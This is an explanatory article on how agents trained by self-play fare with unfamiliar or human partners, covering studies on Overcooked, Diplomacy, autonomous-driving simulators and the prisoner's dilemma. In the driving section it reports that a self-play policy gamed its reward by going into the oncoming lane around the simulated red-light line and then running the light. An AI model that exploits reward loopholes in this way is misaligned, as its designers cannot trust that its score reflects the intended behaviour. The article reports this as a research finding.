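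Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied kitchens with varied partners, but did not get good results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a population of agents across many kitchens, then trained a cooperator to play with them and to predict what would happen next in the game. Predicting this well requires some idea of what the partner will do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens where the cooperator had never trained, it scored significantly higher than cross-environment self-play, and also higher than four earlier methods that had trained in those kitchens. Without the prediction task, its cross-play scores dropped clearly. Training in varied kitchens therefore accounted for much of the cooperator's performance, but training with varied partners still improved it.

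### A partner that starts late

If the convention lies in a single habit, varying that habit may be enough. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026), in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a simulated hand. The robot and the hand have different jobs and separate networks, so they are not strictly copies, but they learn together and share most of the reward. The robot from the first of two training runs succeeded in 95% of handovers with its own partner and 96% with the partner from the other run, but only 30.5% with scripted partners.

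The researchers then changed the original partner one behavior at a time. Removing its small corrections of position or tilt made no difference, but making it start one second late cut success from 95% to 6%. Waiting reduces both players' reward, so the partner had always started immediately, and the robot had learned to reach for where the parcel would be at that moment. Half of the training games had used a pool that also held up to eight checkpoints of the partner, but these also started immediately.

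Khoshnazar and colleagues then continued the training, but made the partner wait a random time of up to one second before starting each game. The robot could not know the delay in advance. Its success with scripted partners rose from 30.5% to about 80% in both runs, while the same amount of extra training without the delay raised it only to 35% and 41%. Freezing the partner's network and changing only its starting time worked just as well, so the robot did not need a new partner or one that kept learning.

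The fix took little effort because the researchers already knew which habit had failed. A population of partners may cover habits that nobody has thought of, but it can also miss an obvious one, as the pool of checkpoints did. Random delays did not prepare the robot for every unfamiliar partner either. One scripted partner pulled the parcel away for good if the robot moved it more than three centimetres before the partner let go, and every version of the robot failed with this partner more than 95% of the time.

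## Diplomacy: a strong self-taught player among people

Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi share one reward, so neither gains by betraying the other. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for the same territory and only one can win outright, but none can make much progress without help from a rival. Self-play produced an agent that beats top players in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, an agent trained the same way ranked 32nd of 43 players in a tournament with people.

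The board is a map of Europe at the start of the First World War, divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units. Every turn, all players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally needs support. Support counts only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises are not binding. In the *no-press* version, they cannot talk and can signal only through their orders.

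Many games end in a draw. In the experiments below, a player with C centres in a drawn game scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. For example, a player with 10 centres scores 51% if the other six have 4 each. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Why alliances remove the guarantee

Diplomacy is a zero-sum game because the scores always add up to 100%, but the guarantee for self-play holds only for games with exactly two players. With seven players, two can both gain at the expense of a third, and a player's score depends on whom the others choose to help. An equilibrium policy is a best response only to the other six policies in that equilibrium, and the people a self-play agent plays with follow different policies.

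*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who would both gain from attacking a third. They have to coordinate on who attacks, who supports and where. Each plan can be an equilibrium, but the attack fails if the two players follow different plans. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player loses nothing by playing its half of one equilibrium against an opponent's half of another.

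### An offer that a copy would accept

The ultimatum game is a simple example of how a policy can work well with copies of itself but not with people. A proposer offers a responder a share of ten coins, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. During training, the responder earns more by accepting a low offer than by refusing it, so it learns to accept any positive amount. The proposer's best response is then to offer one coin and keep nine.

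People usually offer 40–50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). At that rate, a proposer who offers people one of ten coins keeps the other nine half the time, earning 4.5 on average. An even split would earn about five, because people rarely refuse it. More practice against a copy would not correct the low offer, because the copy never refuses it.

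Theory predicts this outcome, but learning does not always lead to it. If the responder refuses anything below five coins, the proposer's best response is to offer five. The responder then loses nothing by its threat, so the even split is also an equilibrium. Copies that settle on it early may meet too few low offers to learn to accept them. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) notes that populations in some evolutionary models come to make high offers and reject low ones. The 2026 review also describes reinforcement learners that reach fairer splits when they learn from past games and value future rewards. Copies may therefore arrive at the human custom, but their scores against each other do not show whether they have.

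### A Diplomacy agent without human data

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, and everyone moves at once, so AlphaZero's tree search does not work. DORA instead treats each turn as a small game of its own:

1. A policy network proposes a limited number of combinations of orders for each player.
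2. A value network estimates how well each player would do after the turn, and the program uses these estimates to compute an approximate equilibrium.
3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, adds any new combination that does better against the equilibrium, and computes the equilibrium again.
4. The copies play this equilibrium. Training then teaches the policy network to propose the orders in it and the value network to predict its outcome.

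In the two-player version, France fights Austria on the full map. DORA played 26 games against leading human players, who could first practise against it as often as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. Like KataGo, DORA was still exploitable, and an opponent trained to beat the frozen agent won 90.5% of games.

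For the full no-press game, the researchers trained a new DORA agent and tested it with three other agents, placing DORA alone among six copies of the other agent and the other agent alone among six copies of DORA. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, DipNet, which learned to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games. The second, SearchBot (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), combines imitation with a search one turn ahead and ranked in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website. The third started with networks trained on human games and then improved by DORA's method, except that its proposed orders during training games always came from the original human-trained network.

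| Newcomer | Six copies of | Newcomer's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

### Different equilibria or weak play?

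A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, and a single DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots. Both scores are below an even share of one seventh, so neither agent is simply stronger than the other. One would expect this result if the two follow different conventions. Skill still matters, since DORA beat the much weaker DipNet even when playing against six copies of it.

The two runs of DORA are the best evidence, because they used the same method and differed only in their random start. Each scored far below a seventh among copies of the other, so a difference in strength can't explain both results. The agent that started from human games scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, which shows that DORA's method can produce a strong player among human-like agents if it starts from human habits. But that agent and DORA each failed among copies of the other.

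Noam Brown, who worked on DORA, explained on the podcast No Priors that a self-taught bot supports the move that would be obvious to its copies, and that people who expected a different move work with someone else.

DORA may have played weakly as well as having incompatible conventions. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) had three expert players judge DORA's games against people without knowing which agent they were judging. One wrote that DORA often attacked too many players at once and did not consider that they would turn against it. Another wrote that it did not seem to allow for vindictiveness. A vindictive player accepts a loss to punish someone, like a responder who refuses a low offer, and DORA may have seen little of this among its copies. The experts also criticised its defence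 and its openings, and one saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. Different equilibria explain why both sides did badly as newcomers, but DORA may also have learned the seven-player game less well than the two-player one.

### Self-play with a human anchor

An agent that only imitates people fits in with them but plays weakly. Starting self-play from an imitator makes it stronger, but as training continues, the agent's play moves away from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL that keeps pulling the agent back. Each player i maximises

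u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ·D(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's policy, π_−i stands for the policies of all the others, and u_i is the player's expected reward. The human anchor τ_i is the imitator's policy. The distance between the two policies is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)),

summed over all actions a. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows when the player often chooses actions that people seldom choose. The weight λ sets the cost of this distance. At λ = 0 the player cares only about reward, and the human data has no influence. As λ grows towards infinity, the player simply imitates people.

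For values in between, suppose the other players' policies are fixed and action a has an expected reward of Q(a). The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by five percentage points, or 0.05. The player chooses B 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.01. If people chose B only once in 100,000 turns, the same gain at λ = 0.01 would raise its probability to 0.15%. A moderate λ therefore lets the player pick the better of two familiar moves, but the player needs a much larger gain to adopt a move that people almost never make.

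Jacob and colleagues first used the anchor only when the agent planned its next move. Staying closer to human play did not always make the agent weaker. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. With a weaker anchor, λ = 0.001, it predicted people better than a search without the anchor and scored about 5% more among human-like opponents.

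### Diplodocus against people

In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues built this idea into self-play. Their Diplodocus agents trained much as DORA did, but computed each turn's equilibrium with a penalty for departing from a human-like anchor policy, which stayed the same throughout training. Because people differ in how closely they follow common habits, the program drew each player's λ, the strength of the penalty, from a set of values. When the finished agent chose its own orders, it used a λ of only 0.0001 on every turn but the first, so it played mainly for reward while planning for opponents who mostly stayed closer to human habits.

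The researchers then held a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Every game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. Nobody knew which player was the agent. The organisers paid people by the hour so that nobody would gain by colluding.

| Agent | Other players in training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies, with a human anchor | 27% | 1 |
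| Diplodocus-Low | Copies, with a weaker pull for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | A fixed model of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies only | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games and corrects for the strength of the opponents and the starting positions. The averages have standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA's deficit, however, is too large to explain by chance. Its average was close to a seventh, so it did about as well as an average player, whereas it had dominated the two-player game.

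BRBot learned a best response to the imitator, so its results allow a comparison between self-play and training on human data alone. The four-point gap between BRBot and Diplodocus could be chance. The gap was larger in games among AI agents, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%, but five of the eight other agents in that test planned with the same kind of anchor as Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot overfitted to the imitator, which makes bad mistakes more often than people do. Anchored self-play corrects many of those mistakes in the simulated opponents, so the learner cannot rely on them.

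All three experts picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Another expert said Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to Hanabi, again with a fixed anchor to prevent drift. Other researchers have used the idea to train simulated drivers. When the Diplodocus paper appeared, methods that use no human data, such as Other-Play, had not matched people in cooperative games of this size.

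### Negotiating in words

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game with negotiation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its strategy by self-play with a penalty for moving too far from human behaviour. A separate language model, trained on internet text and on messages from about 40,000 human games, writes Cicero's messages to other players. For each message, the planning program first chooses moves for Cicero and the recipient, and the language model then writes text to fit them. Because this model learned from human messages, its language did not drift into a private code, as can happen when agents develop language through self-play.

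Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where the other players did not know they were playing with a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This shows that an agent can combine self-play with negotiation with people, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not enter a version without the penalty for departing from human play, so the games do not measure how much the penalty contributed.

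### Language models at the board

Since 2025, researchers have mostly worked with general language models, which are trained on large amounts of human writing. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to choose orders, and the resulting agent beats Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. The training examples come from other models that search for an equilibrium, and the paper leaves self-play by the agent itself to future work.

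*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of negotiation, the model records its goals, rates every rival on a scale from enemy to ally and notes whether it intends to keep its agreements. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares messages written by language models and by people, and relates tactics such as reassurance to success in the game. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models on the full game by reinforcement learning and analyses two large training runs, only one of which improved the model's play.

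None of these projects repeats the test that DORA failed, in which an agent trained without human data plays among people. So the finding that self-play from scratch is not enough in seven-player Diplomacy still stands, although it rests mainly on one algorithm. It may matter less for language models, because they learn many human conventions before self-play begins. In a simpler negotiation game, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) found that self-play improved a language model's results with people. It is unclear whether this would also happen in Diplomacy, since the agents that started from human games still drifted away from human play during training.

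## Driving: copies, unfamiliar traffic and a little human data

Driving is a mixed-motive game because drivers are heading for different places but none of them wants a crash. When two cars reach a junction together, both drivers would like to go first, and they have a second or two to settle the order without talking. Which car goes first hardly matters, as long as both drivers expect the same one to go. In 2025, a team at Apple reported that a driver trained only with its own copies had beaten the best existing systems on three benchmarks, two of them built from recorded traffic. DORA's poor result among people in Diplomacy had suggested that such a driver might do badly in human traffic.

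### One policy for every road user

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW. A single network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in it, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each agent starts at a random place and has to reach a random goal on one of eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and flips.

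If all the copies wanted the same things, the learner would only ever meet one style of driving. GIGAFLOW avoids this by changing the reward from agent to agent. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum

r = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃ + …

Each f measures one aspect of driving, such as reaching the goal, colliding, drifting from the middle of the lane, running a red light or braking sharply. The program draws the weights w at random for each agent and gives them to the policy as an input. The same network can therefore drive cautiously or recklessly, depending on w. Some agents run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

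*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a later system, modelled on GIGAFLOW, that shows how much the reward weights can matter. A driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C·(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 0.9 loses 1.8, more than it gains from seven waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1, less than it gains from one.

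Agents in GIGAFLOW see the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby traffic but not the other agents' goals or reward weights. An agent cannot tell whether an approaching car is cautious or reckless until it sees how that car moves, so it cannot rely on others to behave as it would. These hidden differences give self-play some of the variety of a population with only one network to train.

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the paper's figure of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training algorithm discards the steps where the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, which make up as much as 80% of the total.

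Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstacle forced several lanes of traffic into one. After a billion steps, only the cars that were already on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or 90 million km, all the cars did. In another test, road closures made three streams of traffic merge without lights, and it took a trillion steps before every car got through reliably.

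### What the benchmarks measured

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy, without further training, on CARLA, which has hand-designed hazards, and on nuPlan and Waymax, which rebuild short scenes from recorded traffic. On each benchmark, it beat the previous best system, which engineers had built or trained for that benchmark. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed these collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, either a car controlled by the benchmark caused the crash or the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

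In both nuPlan and Waymax, a simple rule-based program called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the surrounding cars, so the abstract's description of these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers" is misleading. The program sets a car's acceleration from its current speed and the gap to the car ahead. In Waymax the cars follow paths that real drivers took, but the program sets their speed. The results therefore show that the policy can handle unfamiliar but predictable traffic, which is a weaker finding than showing it can handle human drivers.

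Another much-quoted figure comes from a test in which every car ran the same policy, with the same reward weights putting safety first. Each car drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But human drivers share the road with strangers rather than copies of themselves. In Hanabi and Overcooked, scores among copies did not predict how agents would do with anyone else.

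The policy moves somewhat like a person. On a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated movements with recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.62, better than several models trained to imitate people. However, it has driven only in simulation, and the simulator largely omits the problem of recognising objects from camera or sensor data. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a later self-play simulator, also criticises GIGAFLOW for using only synthetic maps and giving all agents the same dynamics, although the GIGAFLOW paper describes agents that differ in size and turning radius.

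### How different the copies are

Random reward weights add variety only if they change how the agents drive. Sisask and colleagues checked this in the last tenth of a training run. Cars with a collision weight C below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 19% of random pairs would include one, but 49% of collisions did. The weight for leaving the road also mattered, but only below 0.25. Cars with weights above that, about three quarters of the range, kept away from the road's edge equally well.

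In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a similar policy and changed one setting at a time. Halving the reward's speed limit slowed cars by 2.2 metres per second on average. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the at-fault collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. Cutting the reward for staying parallel to the lane to about a fiftieth of its original value had no clear effect, apparently because other parts of the reward already kept cars aligned with the lane.

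So the copies differ less than the spread of their weights suggests, and only in how they trade off the items on one fixed list. If nothing on the list concerns who goes first at a junction, no choice of weights can produce a driver who insists on having priority.

### Rule-based cars and recorded people

Distelzweig and colleagues also built a benchmark, BehaviorBench, to test how a self-play driver performs when the other cars aren't driven by copies of it. For the main test, they trained a policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with the same weights for every copy. They selected 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic. The policy drove one car, and the researchers varied what controlled the others.

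A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The table compares the self-play policy with a rule-based planner that tries out 15 simple trajectories at each step and picks the best. The collision columns count only collisions that the tested car caused.

| Other traffic | Self-play score | Planner score | Self-play collisions | Planner collisions |
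|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Rule-based cars | 45.1 | 24.1 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Model that imitates people | 47.2 | 30.4 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 20.7 | 21.2% | 3.1% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the traffic they trained with. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. The self-play policy's score fell by 24% with rule-based cars and 38% with replayed people, but the planner, which had no training partners, also scored 18% and 29% lower, so much of the drop comes from the traffic being harder.

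The collisions are more convincing evidence. The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions with rule-based cars as in self-play traffic, and about forty times as many with replayed people. The planner's collision rate roughly doubled with rule-based cars and tripled with replayed people. However, the planner cannot change lanes and reached its goal in less than a third of the scenes, so it often avoided collisions by waiting.

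The self-play policy scored lower among cautious cars (40.1) than among aggressive ones (46.5), probably because cars that keep giving way also block the road. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, most of them routine, its score fell less, from 64.6 with self-play traffic to 58.1 with rule-based cars and 53.4 with replayed human drivers.

Training for longer, up to 100 billion steps, did not steadily reduce collisions with rule-based cars. The collision rate stayed about ten times as high as with self-play traffic, where it was close to zero at every checkpoint tested. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened this gap.

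Distelzweig and colleagues regard GIGAFLOW's random reward weights as a convincing solution, but their results give it little support at this scale. In the difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, their policy with random weights, set to a normal style, caused collisions in 3.7% of drives, compared with 4.0% for the simple policy. The two policies also had different controls, and both trained for about a tenth as many steps as GIGAFLOW's, so the comparison does not show that random weights fail. But it suggests that GIGAFLOW's robustness may depend as much on its scale as on its varied copies.

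Their remedy lets the planner drive and uses the self-play policy only when all 15 trajectories fail. The program then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. This raised the score from 45 to 57 with rule-based cars and from 37 to 52 with replayed human traffic. But the combined driver still did best with self-play traffic, scoring 74.

### Independent runs that drive well together

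Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy first learned to imitate recorded drivers in Boston. In the second stage, called NOMAD, it practised with copies of itself on the map of Singapore and was penalised for deviating from the policy learned in Boston. The share of cars that reached their goals in Singapore rose from 42% to more than 90%.

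The researchers repeated this training five times with different random seeds and paired every resulting policy with every other. At the most successful checkpoint, cars reached their goals in 94.3% of cases, both with their own copies and with policies from other runs. Earlier checkpoints and other pairs of cities gave much the same result. In Hanabi, by contrast, self-play agents from different runs played very badly together.

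Both findings can be true because NOMAD paired drivers with strangers that had learned in the same way, while BehaviorBench introduced strangers of a different kind. If every run of the earlier matching game settles on A, the agents score perfectly in cross-play but can't cope with a partner who plays B. Cross-play between similar runs was misleading in the same way in Lauffer and colleagues' Overcooked experiments.

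NOMAD's five runs were likely to settle on the same habits because they shared a map, a reward and an algorithm, and all of them started from an imitator of Boston drivers and kept being pulled back towards it. Wang and colleagues credit this shared human-like starting point for the agreement. Its use means that NOMAD is not pure self-play. The researchers also trained some policies without the imitator, which reached their goals in about 99% of cases among copies but moved less like people. The cross-play test did not include these policies, so it remains unclear whether pure self-play runs would agree as closely.

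The traffic was also light. The median test scene in Singapore contained three vehicles, about half of which were moving at the start, so two policies that handled junctions differently would rarely have come into conflict.

NOMAD's drivers also had trouble with less familiar traffic. Fewer reached their goals when all the other cars replayed recorded human trips than when the other cars were driven by copies, although they still did far better than the imitator. Wang and colleagues explain that a merge may succeed in self-play because the other car makes room, then fail when the other car does not respond.

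### Traffic rules that emerge and rules that do not

Behavior at stop lines is one example of such a habit. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, want to put a driving policy trained by self-play on the city's streets. They trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, then tested whether it followed traffic rules that the reward did not specify. During the tests they set every penalty to its maximum, so the policy drove as carefully as it could.

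The policy learned to turn from the correct lane. It started 128 test scenes in the wrong lane for its turn and changed lanes in time in 127 of them. Before right turns it usually moved over at once, but before left turns it waited until the last one to three seconds. The reward has no term for turning lanes, but it favours the correct lane indirectly, because the policy earns reward for following its lane and reaching waypoints, and a car that turns across its neighbour's path risks a collision.

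Yielding did not emerge in the same way. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a stop line, which on this map means its driver has to give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, so it was apparently ignoring them.

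Copies evidently use some other cue to decide who goes first, and it works perfectly among them. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, but in more than half of these scenes it would have pulled out. A test that ran copies together and counted only collisions would have missed this.

At crosswalks, the car stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian stood waiting. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never hesitated or turned back, which may be why the policy learned to aim for the space behind them.

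The policy also exploited a loophole in how the simulator represents red lights. A red light there is a red line across the lane that enters the junction, and crossing the line reduces the reward. On the CARLA benchmark, the policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and continued through the red light. Sisask and colleagues looked at 110 red-light violations and found this behaviour in about 16% of them. Most of the rest happened because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully in the junction when the light changes.

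GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights in CARLA, although the Tartu team believes its reward was much the same as theirs. The team does not know what explains the difference. Their two networks had about a tenth as many parameters and much less training, and they did worse on the benchmark overall. The one that was better at completing routes had a driving score of 29 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's policy. That network sometimes got stuck when it pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, because both cars braked and then stayed where they were.

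Penalising a car for being in the junction on red, for example, could close the traffic-light loophole. Yielding is harder to fix because the reward would have to depend on whether a car yielded, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute that. They suggest learning such behaviour from people instead.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving that would take. Their method, which they call spiced self-play, uses a human anchor, as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy:

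1. Train a policy τ to imitate a small sample of human driving. The 30-minute sample consists of about 200 recordings of nine seconds each, made by Waymo's cars with a person at the wheel.
2. Freeze τ and train a new policy π from scratch by self-play, with copies in control of all the traffic. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.
3. Throughout the training, add a penalty of λ·D(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075.

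Here D is the same distance as in Diplomacy's penalty, but with the two policies swapped, so the driving penalty strongly discourages the learner from completely dropping something that people do. Suppose people in some situation brake 30% of the time and drive on 70% of the time. If the learner brakes 20% of the time, the distance is 0.03, and if it brakes 1% of the time, the distance is 0.78. If it never brakes, the distance is infinite, whereas in Diplomacy's version it would be 0.36.

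Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers then tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where all other road users replayed recorded human trips. For comparison, they tested SMART, a leading imitation model, including a version trained on Waymo's full training set, about 52 days of driving.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Safe arrivals |
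|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
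| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model that had 2,500 times as much data. But cars left the road more than twice as often as with pure self-play, so the share of safe arrivals barely moved. The human data mainly changed the kind of failure, which is still an improvement if the remaining collisions do less harm, and they seem to. An anchored policy caused about one collision with an impact above 15 miles per hour, compared with about 50 for pure self-play.

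With only ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9% and safe arrivals dropped. The increase came from collisions that were the other car's fault, which rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. One likely reason is that anchored policies drive more slowly, and a replayed car cannot brake for a slow car in front of it. Anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play.

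Speed may also explain some of the improvement. The reward is worth more the sooner it arrives, so cars trained by pure self-play learned to drive very fast and swerve around other traffic. A policy that imitates human speed will cause fewer crashes even if it has learned nothing about who gives way to whom. Cornelisse and colleagues report that anchored cars keep longer distances, cut in less and yield more at junctions, but this comes from watching videos rather than from a count like the one in Tartu.

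The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor imitates. The maps, starting positions and destinations came from a larger set of up to 50,000 recorded scenes. Pure self-play used them too, so the comparison is fair, but a developer repeating the method elsewhere would need more than half an hour of recordings.

The anchor trained on 30 minutes of data arrived safely in only 37% of scenes among replayed cars, while the policy trained with it did so in 97%. This result suggests that the anchor need not be very good. It also partly answers an objection in *TerraZero*, which warns that such penalties tie a policy to recorded driving and keep self-play from exploring further. *SPACeR* (2025) instead anchored self-play to a large imitation model, which, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, had learned from all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes.

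All these collision rates depend on replayed drivers, who follow their recorded paths whatever the car beside them does. This makes some collisions unavoidable. A real driver might prevent others by braking, or cause new ones by reacting badly. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In randomly chosen Waymo scenes with replayed traffic, pure self-play caused collisions in 2.1% of cases in this study and 9.5% in BehaviorBench, which used different controls and rules for assigning blame. In the 200 most difficult scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, but still did better than pure self-play and imitation.

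Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some policies directly among replayed cars. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, fewer than any anchored policy. Among their own copies, however, they collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes, compared with 0.2% or fewer for policies with at least 30 minutes of human data. The policies trained among replayed cars had adapted to traffic that never reacts, much as BehaviorBench's policy had adapted to traffic that drives the way it does.

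## The prisoner's dilemma: when training partners lead to cooperation

Two drivers who meet at a junction both gain by agreeing on who goes first. Agreement is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where to *cooperate* means to stay silent and to *defect* means to confess. An agent that always plays its own copy can learn to do either, depending on how the training algorithm treats the copy. Defecting is the best response to any policy, but the copy always follows the same policy as the agent, which is a reason to cooperate.

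### One game, two updates

In a common version of the game, players score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other 0. A player who cooperates with probability p, against one who cooperates with probability q, scores on average

u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

In self-play one network plays both sides, so their probabilities of cooperating, p and q, are equal. Suppose each side's update accounts only for the effect of its own action and treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. The score then changes with p at a rate of −1 − q, or −1 − p, since p and q are equal. This is negative for every p, so training lowers the probability of cooperation until the copies always defect and score 1 each.

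Suppose the update also accounts for the copy's matching change. Setting q = p gives an average score of 1 + 3p − p², which changes at a rate of 3 − 2p. This rate is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the copies learn to cooperate and score 3 each. If p starts at 0.5 and training moves it by a tenth of the rate, one update lowers p to 0.35 if it leaves out the copy's change and raises p to 0.7 if it includes it.

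The two rates differ by 4 − p, which is how much a player's cooperation adds to the other player's score. Counting the matching change therefore has the same effect as rewarding each player with the sum of both scores. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves this equivalence for its own self-play method in symmetric games.

An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, like the one that trained the Generals.io agent, credits each move with the reward of the player who made it. It therefore ignores the matching change in the copy's behavior and leads to defection. When both players share weights, changing one player's weights also changes the other's, as *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) points out. To define the update, the algorithm has to treat the copy as a separate player that happens to behave identically.

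The choice of update matters less in other kinds of games. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy always scores zero on average against its copy, so an update that counted the copy's matching change would never change the policy. In a symmetric cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so the two updates point the same way. The updates can point in opposite directions only when the players' interests partly conflict.

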